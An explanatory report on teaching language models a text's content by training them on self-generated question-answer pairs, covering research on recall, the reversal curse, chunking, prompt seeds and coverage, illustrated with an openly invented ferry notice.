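# Training language models on questions and answers they write about a text

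## What the method is and the terms it needs

Training on questions and answers teaches a language model the content of a document or collection, called the *source text*. A model called the *generator* writes questions about the source text and answers them with the text in view. Each question with its answer is a *QA pair*. The model being taught then trains on these pairs until it can answer without the text. The pairs are *self-generated* if the generator is that model or a copy of it.

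The usual candidates are texts that people ask about again and again. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, list technical manuals, scientific literature, legal texts and the internal knowledge of organisations. A much smaller text is enough to show how the method works, such as this invented notice:

> The Orrin Sound Line was a passenger ferry service on the west coast. Marta Velling, a rope maker, founded it, and the first boat sailed in 1911. The ferries ran between Haverness, on the mainland, and the island of Skell. Islanders took them to reach the market and the doctor, and in summer they brought walkers and birdwatchers to Skell. The largest ship, the *Grey Petrel*, carried mail and livestock as well as passengers. The line stayed busy to the end. It closed because silt filled the harbour at Skell and the owners could not pay for dredging. The old ticket office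 at Haverness is now a café.

Five facts in the text matter here: the founder (Marta Velling), the opening year (1911), the route (Haverness to Skell), the largest ship (the *Grey Petrel*) and the reason for closure (silt in the harbour at Skell). The line is fictional, so a model can't have learned these facts elsewhere.

### Weights and prompts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, producing an answer one token at a time.

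The weights are the adjustable numbers inside that computation, about eight billion of them in a fairly small model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Training sets them by running the model over real text, comparing its predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifting the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Conversations with the model after training do not change the weights.

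A fact can therefore reach an answer either from the weights, if the training text contained it, or from the prompt, which is the text the model receives along with the question. Nearly any current model will name Marta Velling if the ferry notice is in the prompt. Without the notice, the model can only guess, and it may well guess that a new bridge caused the closure, since bridges have replaced many real ferries.

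Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared answering with a source text to taking an open-book exam, and answering without one to taking a closed-book exam, where candidates must rely on what they have studied. In this report, *open-book* answering means that the source text is in the prompt, and *closed-book* answering means that it is not. Roberts and his co-authors fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer trivia questions from the question alone. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 23.8% for a model with 220 million weights to 42.3% for one with 11 billion. This shows that weights store facts and that larger models store more of them. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned any particular fact, and the T5 models produced realistic-looking wrong answers when they were unsure.

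A model scores much lower closed-book than open-book on questions about a specific document. Cho and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about twenty research papers before any training on those papers. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.148 closed-book and 0.764 with the paper in the prompt. Training on a text is meant to raise the closed-book score to the open-book level.

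Text in the prompt also has a physical form inside the model. Most current models process text by attention. For each token, each layer computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The layer's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}\, v_j$$

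where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Earlier tokens whose keys match the current query count for more. Their keys and values never change as the text grows, so the software keeps them instead of computing them again. This store is the *KV cache*. After the model has read the ferry notice, the KV cache is the notice, in the only form the model can use.

### Ways of changing the weights

A model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, which is next-token prediction on an enormous body of text. *Continued pretraining* is the same training on new running text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, call the knowledge a model acquires this way parametric, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the responses the model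 should give. The arithmetic is almost identical, but the data takes a different form, and the model is often corrected on only some of the tokens. In fine-tuning on QA pairs, these are usually the tokens of the answer.

A model can learn to recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. This is the reason for writing questions about the notice instead of taking the more obvious approach, continued pretraining on the notice alone.

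Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, and it produces a complete new copy of the model for each document collection. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that trains far fewer weights. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$, the method keeps $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling constant). If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then $B$ is 4,096 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 4,096, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user chooses. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method could cut the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold.

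The added matrices make up a *LoRA adapter*, a separate file that an operator can load, remove or exchange without changing the original model. The file is not always small. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, for example, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters of rank 64 with 103 million parameters, which took up 413 megabytes.

Trained content can also be stored outside the model's weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) freeze the model and train a small KV cache instead, which the model then attends to as if it had read the text. The QA pairs serve the same purpose in either case.

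### Why not leave the text in the prompt

The ferry notice is under 200 tokens long, so pasting it into the prompt works and there is no reason to train a model on it. Training becomes worth considering when the text is long and there are many questions about it.

A KV cache grows in proportion to the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues put the memory for a single question over a 128,000-token text at 84 gigabyts for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. When they lengthened the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens, the peak output of an 8-billion-weight Llama on one H100, a common data-centre chip, fell 77-fold. Customers of a commercial model pay for long texts by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives $8 per million input tokens, so a 500,000-token manual would add $4 to every question. But reading tokens back from a stored cache costs only $0.20 per million, which lowers the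 cost of the manual to $0.10 a question once the cache is in place. At that rate, a help desk with 100,000 questions a month would still pay $10,000 a month, while a lawyer with thirty would pay $3.

Caching does not increase the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* announced a window of a million tokens, enough for several long books. Figuerola Hurtado has in mind collections of tens of thousands of documents, which will not fit.

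The standard way to answer questions about a large collection of text is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, which finds the relevant passages when a question arrives and puts only those in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method using Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned each passage and each question into a vector and returned the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator then wrote the answer from those passages. Knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to revise or inspect, but with RAG an operator can update the system's knowledge by replacing passages, and a reader can check where an answer came from.

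Retrieval has a weakness too, which appears when no single passage answers the question. Suppose an archive holds four hundred notices like the one above, and someone asks whether ferry lines on that coast usually closed for lack of passengers or lack of a usable harbour. A retriever that returns the five best matches leaves out the other 395. More generally, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that choosing a few passages under a fixed budget can fragment the evidence and make it harder to use a long document as a whole.

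Yang and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of teaching a model a subject. Their example is a new area of mathematics that exists only in a few textbooks. Models do well at linear algebra because the web has lecture notes, forum discussions and working code that approach the same ideas in many ways. A retriever can fetch the right page of the new textbook but can't give the model that kind of familiarity. Whether training on generated text can do so has to be tested, and Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best alongside prompts and retrieval, seldom on their own.

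### The procedure in five steps

1. Cut the source text into chunks. A *chunk* is a passage that the generator sees on its own. The ferry notice fits into one; a book needs hundreds.

2. Ask. The generator reads a chunk and writes questions about it. Each question has to make sense to someone who cannot see the chunk, because the trained model will not see it. "When did it open?" is useless. Yang and colleagues give the example "Where was he born?", and they repaired such questions in their own test set by adding the title and author of the article.

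3. Answer with the chunk in view. The generator now takes an open-book exam on its own questions. Two pairs from the notice might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who founded the Orrin Sound Line? | Marta Velling, a rope maker, founded the Orrin Sound Line. |
| Why did the Orrin Sound Line close? | Silt filled the harbour at Skell, and the owners could not pay for dredging. |

4. Train on the pairs, with the chunk removed. The model receives only the question, and training raises the probability it assigns to the answer.

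5. Test closed-book. The examiner uses questions that were not among the training pairs, for instance "What put an end to the ferry to Skell?"

In symbols, let $K$ be the chunk, $Q$ a question and $A$ its answer, with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$ The generator draws the answer from $p(A \mid K, Q)$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make

$$-\sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid Q, a_{<j})$$

as small as possible, where $a_{<j}$ stands for the answer tokens before $a_j$. $K$ appears in the formula for writing the answer and is missing from the formula for training on it. To give the same answer without $K$, the model has to carry the relevant part of $K$ in its weights.

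Training can teach the model only what the pairs contain. The two pairs in the table alone would not teach it the name of the largest ship.

Figuerola Hurtado, an independent researcher, ran all five steps on a collection of 15 documents. A strong language model extracted claims from the chunks, each with a supporting word-for-word quotation, and wrote eight training questions and two test questions per claim. The model being trained was a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 with a LoRA adapter. The adapter was trained first on the chunks and paraphrases of them, then on the question-answer pairs. Without the adapter or the text, the model scored about 0% on the test questions. With the adapter, and after a round of cleaning up the pairs, it correctly answered 84.2% of the questions that had a known answer.

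That is a large effect, though the number slightly overstates the method's benefit. It comes from a single training run, and the scoring accepted partial matches. Requiring exact matches lowered the pass rates of his 15-document runs by 11 to 14 points. The test questions also reworded claims that the model had already practised eight times, so they measure whether the model can still recall a practised fact when the wording changes. They don't cover facts that the generator never extracted.

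### Where the procedure came from

Most of these steps were in place by 2021. In *PAQ*, Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) aimed to generate in advance the questions that people were likely to ask of Wikipedia. They used four models in sequence. The first picked promising 100-word passages, the second marked phrases in them that could serve as answers, and the third wrote a question for each phrase. The fourth answered each question with access to all of Wikipedia, without being told which passage the question came from. A question-answer pair was kept only if this model gave the same answer. The check removed wrong pairs and questions that made sense only next to their passage. Of 279 million questions, 65 million passed.

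Lewis and his co-authors then trained BART-large, a model of about 400 million weights, on the pairs and tested it closed-book on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It answered 32.7% correctly, against 26.5% for the same model without the new pairs. A system that searched the 65 million pairs and returned the answer to the closest question reached 47.7%, so the pairs contained far more than BART-large had memorised from them.

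*PAQ* thus already used chunks of text, generated questions in bulk, checked the answers and included a closed-book test. It chose the answer first and then wrote the question, the reverse of today's procedure, and its answers were phrases taken from the passage. The generators were specialised models that had to be trained on human-written questions, so none of the material was self-generated.

Prompting made the specialised models unnecessary. *Self-QA* (Zhang and Yang, 2023) asks a general-purpose language model for ten questions about a text, as varied as possible, and tells it to "assume that there is no corresponding article to refer to". It then gives the model the text again with one of the questions and asks for a thorough answer that leaves the key information unchanged. The model sometimes ignored these rules and wrote "this" or "based on the above", so Zhang and Yang filtered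 the output and fine-tuned BLOOM-7B, an open model, on the rest. Their stated aim was to store the knowledge in the model's parameters, without a retrieval system.

Those are steps two to four in their present form. *Self-QA* lacks the test. Zhang and Yang report one example, in which their model correctly places the headquarters of the company DXM in Beijing while ChatGPT puts it in Hangzhou. They give no benchmark score and do not name the model that wrote the pairs. Their paper is good evidence of the recipe's origin but provides almost no evidence that it works.

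Eyuboglu and colleagues later had a model quiz itself about chunks of long documents and tested the result on benchmarks with texts of 100,000 tokens or more. The method was in wide use a year after that, when Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) described generated questions and answers in *Self-Study Reconsidered* as "a default way to teach language models".

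## Why a model can recite a text yet fail to answer questions about it

Suppose someone trains a model on the ferry notice alone until it can reproduce the notice word for word. Given the words "The ferries ran between Haverness, on the mainland, and the island of", it continues with "Skell", so its weights contain the fact. But it may still fail to answer "Where did the Orrin Sound Line run?" because it learned to continue the notice from the notice's earlier sentences, and the question includes none of them.

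A model can therefore store a fact without being able to retrieve it. It has stored the fact if some prompt leads it to state the fact, such as the text that precedes the fact in the original passage. It can retrieve the fact if an ordinary question does the same.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 models on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until the perplexity of the articles fell to about 1. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and at 1 it predicts every token with certainty. The model with 7 billion weights had practically memorized the articles, yet it answered only 27.6% of the questions about them correctly. Before this training, it had answered 9.5% correctly without the article in the prompt and 72.2% with it.

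### One wording or many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed an experiment to find the cause. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person got a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute, always in the same order. Each sentence used one of about 50 templates for its attribute. They then trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on only these biographies, so it had no other source for the facts.

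Next they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. By then the model had read the biography of everyone in the test and had practised answering the same kinds of questions about other people, so it only had to apply that practice to the biographies.

The model could predict the start of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, the only attribute that always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed.

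Accuracy rose steeply once each person had several biographies with the same facts:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in shuffled order | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, and probes of the model suggest why. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each token. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model, fed it a biography and tried to predict the person's employer from the hidden state at successive points in the text. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

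The model had apparently stored the employer as what follows a certain birth date, city, university and major. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't contain those details. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them. When the sentence order varies, only the name reliably comes before every fact, so training ties the facts to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the model on a name without a biography. The better a probe could read the attributes from the name, the better the fine-tuned model answered questions.

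Replacing "he" or "she" with the full name in every sentence also helped. The ferry notice has the same weakness as the original biographies because it names the line only once, at the start, and gives the reason for closure six sentences later, in a sentence that uses "It" instead of the name.

QA pairs can substitute for varied biographies if they are included early enough in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained another model on one biography per person, mixed from the start with QA pairs about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the pairs came after the biographies. The model first learned the answers for people who had QA pairs, and learned to retrieve facts about the others much later. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers and looks up the answers in the textbook.

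Varied biographies of some people also help the model answer questions about others. Adding 100,000 further people with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra material had to resemble the biographies.

The near-total failure on single biographies is probably an extreme case, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained only on biographies. Llama-2 had already been trained on much of the web, including many questions with answers, and Jiang and colleagues think this is why it could retrieve over a quarter of the film facts after training on the articles alone. The advantage of varied text has much more general support.

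### The reversal curse

Varied wording does not help a model answer questions that reverse a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name her son.

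GPT-4's training data is secret, so Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled test with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first and the model was given the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training set. Adding other facts in both orders did not help, and neither did a question-and-answer format. Models can reverse a statement without trouble when it is in the prompt.

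The cause is next-token prediction, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. Training on a fact written as "A is B" raises $p(B \mid A)$, the probability of B after a context that contains A. A reversed question depends on $p(A \mid B)$, which this training doesn't directly raise. Similarly, the question "Who founded the Orrin Sound Line?" with the answer "Marta Velling" trains the model to get from the line to its founder, so "What did Marta Velling found?" needs its own question-answer pair. A full-sentence answer, "Marta Velling, a rope maker, founded the Orrin Sound Line", puts the line's name after the founder's, but this probably doesn't solve the problem because the model can copy the line's name from the question.

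Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether a model has to practise producing A. They hid parts of sentences during training and made the model restore them. On the invented celebrities, a Gemma-3 model with 4 billion weights correctly answered 45% of reversed questions about facts it had seen in only one order. When the training never hid the celebrity's name, the score was 0%. The same change reduced the score to 0% on two other datasets.

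Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states for a fact and for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. The model seems to store the two directions as separate entries, which would explain why practice on one helps so little with the other. The two could still be linked in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

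The obvious remedy is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. At equal compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the usual way. With QA pairs, it is enough to have the generator also write questions in the reverse direction.

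There is one partial exception to the rule that the data has to state a fact in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The added sentences contain no information about who married whom, but they raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

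Ma and colleagues prove that this can work in a very simple one-layer model. For a single couple, picture the relevant weights as a small table, with the name in the prompt choosing the column and the name in the answer choosing the row. "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the cell from Alice to Bob, and the identity sentences fill the cells from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. The cell from Bob to Alice is open:

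$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Among tables that fit the data, gradient descent in this model tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower for simple, repetitive tables. In this illustration, the norm is about 2.24 if the open cell holds a 0 and 2 if it holds a 1, so the model learns the reversed fact without being trained on it. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which real models do only roughly. The method also fails half the time, so it is a poor substitute for a reversed question, which takes only a few more tokens to generate.

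### Questions before documents

Allen-Zhu and Li got good results by mixing QA pairs into the training data early. Usually a model trains on documents and then on answering questions. Jiang and colleagues tested putting the QA pairs first. In their method, *pre-instruction-tuning*, the model trains on QA pairs together with the articles they come from, and only then on the new articles. The pairs are all about other films, so the model never trains on questions about the 256 test articles.

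| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then QA pairs | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| QA pairs with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Training the smaller model first on the question-answer pairs alone raised its score further, to 48.1%. Mixing all the data in a single stage gave 39.4%, which was better than the usual order but worse than starting with questions.

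Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to a difference between questions and documents. A QA pair states one fact plainly, while an article combines many facts and leaves the reader to make some of the connections. For instance, the Wikipedia article on *Oppenheimer* names Jennifer Lame as the editor in a sentence that does not mention the film's title. On their account, a model that has practised questions such as "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" has learned how people ask for facts, and it then stores the facts in new articles in a form it can retrieve when asked about them.

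Several checks support this. Trained on the same data, the model scored 38.2% when all the repetitions of a question-answer pair came before its article and 27.2% when the article came first. The gap shrank to under three points when training alternated between pairs and articles, so the order matters less if the model keeps returning to both. Forgetting does not explain why the usual order works poorly, because the score was still 30.2% when the new articles were mixed into the question practice. Giving extra weight to the important words in the articles did not help much either. But all of this evidence comes from test scores, and Jiang and colleagues did not probe the hidden states for a change in how the model stores facts.

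Practising on one subject also helps a model answer questions about another. A model that practised on topics other than film scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for a model trained in the usual order. On 93 questions that users had asked Google, a model pre-instruction-tuned on films scored 29.0%, compared with 21.5% for the usual order.

### Pretraining on nothing but questions and answers

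If early questions help a model absorb documents, a developer could turn the entire pretraining corpus into questions and answers. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *FineInstructions*. They collected queries that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and replaced the specific details with blanks to make about 18 million templates. For each web document, a search model found suitable templates. A small Llama model then filled in the blanks and composed an answer, at least 80% of which had to come word for word from the document. Another model removed the weak pairs, leaving more than a billion. Other models wrote the pairs, so they are not self-generated.

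Patel and colleagues pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, either on ordinary documents or on an equal number of tokens of question-answer pairs made from those documents. They tested the models on MixEval, which combines questions from many academic benchmarks. With a corpus of 23 billion tokens, the model trained on documents scored 17.8% and the model trained on pairs scored 31.7%. With 300 billion tokens, the scores were 24.0% and 33.0%. A model trained on an existing set of question-answer pairs generated from the larger corpus scored 27.1%.

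Better recall of facts accounts for little of the gain on the larger corpus. On the TriviaQA questions in MixEval, which test recall most directly, the score rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%, and training on the existing QA set gave a higher score, 23.0%. The big improvements were on multiple-choice exam questions and on DROP, a test that supplies a passage and asks about it. On the smaller corpus, the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, but the models pretrained on documents had no separate stage of practice in answering questions, so some of the difference must come from familiarity with the task. *FineInstructions* shows that replacing documents with question-answer pairs in pretraining can produce a more useful small model, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model remembers more facts.

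### Recall in the strongest models

The largest models have been trained on so much text that missing facts may no longer be their main problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that most of these models' factual errors now come from failing to recall facts they have stored ("lost keys") rather than from never having stored them ("empty shelves").

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model, given the Wikipedia article up to where the fact appears, usually produced it by either continuing the sentence or answering a question. It counted as known if the model usually got all four questions about it right without the article text. Two of the questions asked about the fact in the order of the article and two in reverse.

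By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. The gap between storage and recall was larger for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and recalled 84.6% of those. It had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages but recalled only 63.3% of those.

Calderon and colleagues found that writing out intermediate reasoning before answering let a model correctly answer questions about 40–65% of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it had not stored. These were single facts that need no chain of deduction, so they conclude that such reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

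The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model gets credit for storage if it passes either of two tests, but credit for knowledge only if it passes all four, so an occasional mistake counts against recall much more than against storage. The definitions are less likely to explain the contrast between popular and obscure pages, because they are the same for both.

Calderon and colleagues' interpretation of the reversal curse is less convincing. Reversed questions were harder for nearly all the models when they had to produce an answer, but no harder in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. But multiple-choice questions include the missing name. When asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, a model can start from "Oasis" and use the direction it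 learned, so it could answer correctly without any link from the club to the band.

A model will probably store less of a new document than GPT-5 has stored of Wikipedia. Wikipedia is prominent in pretraining data, and much of its content also appears elsewhere in other words, whereas an internal manual may exist in only one version. Small models also still fail to store many facts. Gemma3 with 1 billion weights had not stored 85% of the Wikipedia facts, and the 27-billion version had not stored 23%. Training on a private text has to get the model both to store the facts and to recall them, and Calderon and colleagues mention self-generated QA pairs as one possible way to improve recall.

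### What to vary in the pairs

These results predict that a generator should write several pairs for each important fact and make them differ in more than a few words. For the ferry notice, the additions might look like this:

| What changes | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Whose idea was the Orrin Sound Line? | Marta Velling, a rope maker, founded it. |
| Direction | Which ferry service did the rope maker Marta Velling found? | The Orrin Sound Line. |
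| Use | Could a farmer on Skell have sent sheep to Haverness on the line's largest ship? | Yes. The *Grey Petrel* carried livestock as well as mail and passengers. |

The evidence for varying the wording of training text comes mainly from Allen-Zhu and Li's work with biographies. Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing a question made no significant difference to their models' scores. This fits with the case for varied wording, because training on varied text lets users phrase their questions freely later, and those models had probably been trained on the facts in many forms.

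The evidence is clearest for the direction of the questions. In controlled tests, models trained in only one direction, without special help, scored close to zero on reversed questions. Direction matters most for names and terms that users are likely to start from. Someone who finds "Marta Velling" on an old letter will ask who she was, and question-and-answer pairs that always start from the ferry line don't train the model to answer that.

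These studies provide less evidence for including questions that require a model to use a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's follow-up, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), reports that even large models were bad at simple one-step operations on facts in their weights, such as comparing two of them. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed at examples of this kind. These failures are a reason to include such questions, but they do not show how many a model needs.

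Training a model on one sentence repeated many times should not teach it to answer questions about the fact. A thousand copies of "Marta Velling founded the Orrin Sound Line" would teach the model to finish that sentence, but give it no practice at naming the founder when given the line, or at using the fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, where they taught a model twenty facts one after another. The model could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples.

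## Choosing what to ask about the text

A person can read the questions generated from a text as short as the ferry notice and see which facts are missing, but nobody will do that for a 500,000-token manual. The generated questions then determine what the trained model practises, and an operator can influence them only indirectly, mainly through how the text is split, the wording of the request, the number of questions per request and the rule for deleting duplicates.

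### Cutting the text into chunks

In *self-study*, Eyuboglu and colleagues have a model quiz itself about a text, using chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens (roughly 400 to 3,000 words). Short chunks direct the model to different parts of the text and allow the whole text to be longer than the context window.

The chunks start at random points, so they overlap. The overlap helps because a cut can separate a fact from the name it belongs to. If a chunk of the ferry notice began with "It closed because silt filled the harbour", the generator could not write a question that names the ferry line. A chunk that started earlier would contain both the name and the reason for the closure. Cho and colleagues avoid some of these cuts by splitting a document along its headings and sections.

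Overlap also means that the generator is given each passage many times. A random window of $L$ tokens from a text of $N$ tokens includes any given point well inside the text with a probability of about $L/(N-L)$. For a 20,000-token paper and windows of 512 to 1,024 tokens, that is 3 to 5%. Over 4,000 chunks, the point appears more than a hundred times, so if the generator writes no questions about it, lack of exposure is not the reason.

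Training on a collection of documents also requires choosing how often to draw from each one. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) drew documents in proportion to their length, assuming that longer ones contain more facts. In a test on ten company reports, this raised the trained model's accuracy from 62.7% to 64.7%.

### The prompt that requests questions

Self-study picks at random from five kinds of request, called *seed prompts*, none of which mention the subject of the text. Alimaskina and colleagues checked what kinds of passage each seed led to with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the generator. The example requests below are made up for the ferry notice.

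| Seed | Example request | Passages it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In what year did the Orrin Sound Line's first boat sail? | Many numbers (88%) and dates (47%), few section markers (12%) |
| Summary | Summarise what the Orrin Sound Line's ferries carried. | More headings (56%) and lists or tables (48%) than any other seed |
| Structuring | Put the Orrin Sound Line's founder, opening year and largest ship in a table. | Numbers (90%), descriptions of methods (72%), citations (53%) |
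| Use case | I'm planning a history walk in Haverness. What is left of the Orrin Sound Line? | Fewer numbers (68%), more recommended actions (46%) |
| Creative | How might life on Skell have changed after the last ferry? | Similar to use case, with actions at 50% |

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because a seed will often involve numbers if the text contains many of them. The differences between seeds are more informative, and they are moderate.

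Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the five seeds with a single general prompt to ask a question or make a request about the text. The five seeds raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.4% on LongHealth, a set of questions about long fictional patient records. On MTOB, where the model translates from the Kalamang language after studying a grammar book, the seeds raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0 out of 100. They brought no clear gain on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and the researchers suggest this is because those questions take less reasoning.

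Using more kinds of request does not help with every text. Alimaskina and colleagues generated 5,000 questions about a 600-cell table from each seed prompt. Those from the question seed covered 504 cells, those from the summary seed 385, and those from the structuring seed 187. The use-case questions covered only 19 cells and the creative questions none, and most questions of these two kinds had no basis in the table. For a text such as a parts catalogue, it is probably best to generate plain factual questions.

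Cho and colleagues instead get variety from a single detailed prompt. They instruct the generator to mix comparisons, sequences, true-or-false statements, gap-filling and multiple choice, and to add an instruction to some questions, such as a word limit for the answer. The generator must also support each answer with a word-for-word quotation. An operator could use these quotations to mark which sentences already have a question.

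### Questions per request and duplicates

In the original self-study, each call to the generator produces one question. The generator has no record of its earlier questions, so it keeps repeating the most obvious one. If it writes several questions in one call, its context includes the earlier ones as it writes the later ones. Cho and colleagues ask for between 2 and 15, depending on the length of the passage. Hardalov and colleagues ask for 20, each about a different fact or detail, which reduces the compute needed for generation by a factor of up to 20.

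On their ten company reports, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 62.7% with this change. But they also switched the question writer from a model with 8 billion weights to one with 120 billion, so some of the gain may come from the better writer.

Even so, some generated questions repeat others. Cho and colleagues aimed for 4,050 questions per document and kept 616 to 1,286 question-answer pairs after removing near-duplicates and unusable items. Their filter compares the three-character sequences in two questions, including spaces and punctuation. It divides the number of sequences the questions share by the number that occur in either (the Jaccard overlap) and sets the limit at 0.45.

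This kind of filter can delete a question about a separate fact, and it can keep two questions that have the same answer. "What was the Orrin Sound Line's largest ship?" and "What was the Orrin Sound Line's opening year?" ask about different facts, but they overlap by 0.54 because both contain the long name, so the filter would delete one of them. "Who founded the Orrin Sound Line?" and "Whose idea was the ferry to Skell?" have the same answer but overlap by only 0.07, so both would stay. Losing the only question about the opening year does harm, but keeping both questions about the founder doesn't, because varied wording helps recall.

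Counting questions per fact is safer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extract a numbered list of facts before generating anything, and keep at most two questions for each fact. They also apply a text-overlap filter, which would need to allow more overlap for texts where every question repeats a long name.

### Coverage rises fast and then stalls

*Coverage* is the share of the source text that supports at least one generated pair. Alimaskina and colleagues measured it for self-study on three collections: the self-study paper itself (20,001 tokens), ten LongHealth patient records (113,594 tokens) and sixteen QASPER papers (98,017 tokens). Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B generated about 4,000 requests for the first collection and 65,000 for each of the others, using all five seeds. For each request, a judge model copied out the smallest passages, up to three, that the request depended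 on. Text in any of these passages counted as covered.

Coverage reached 93.0–94.2% on the self-study paper, 75.5–86.4% on the patient records and 78.4–81.6% on the research papers. Most of this coverage came from early requests, and later ones mainly reused the same passages. The patient records had more than one request for every two tokens, but at least 13.6% of their text was still uncovered.

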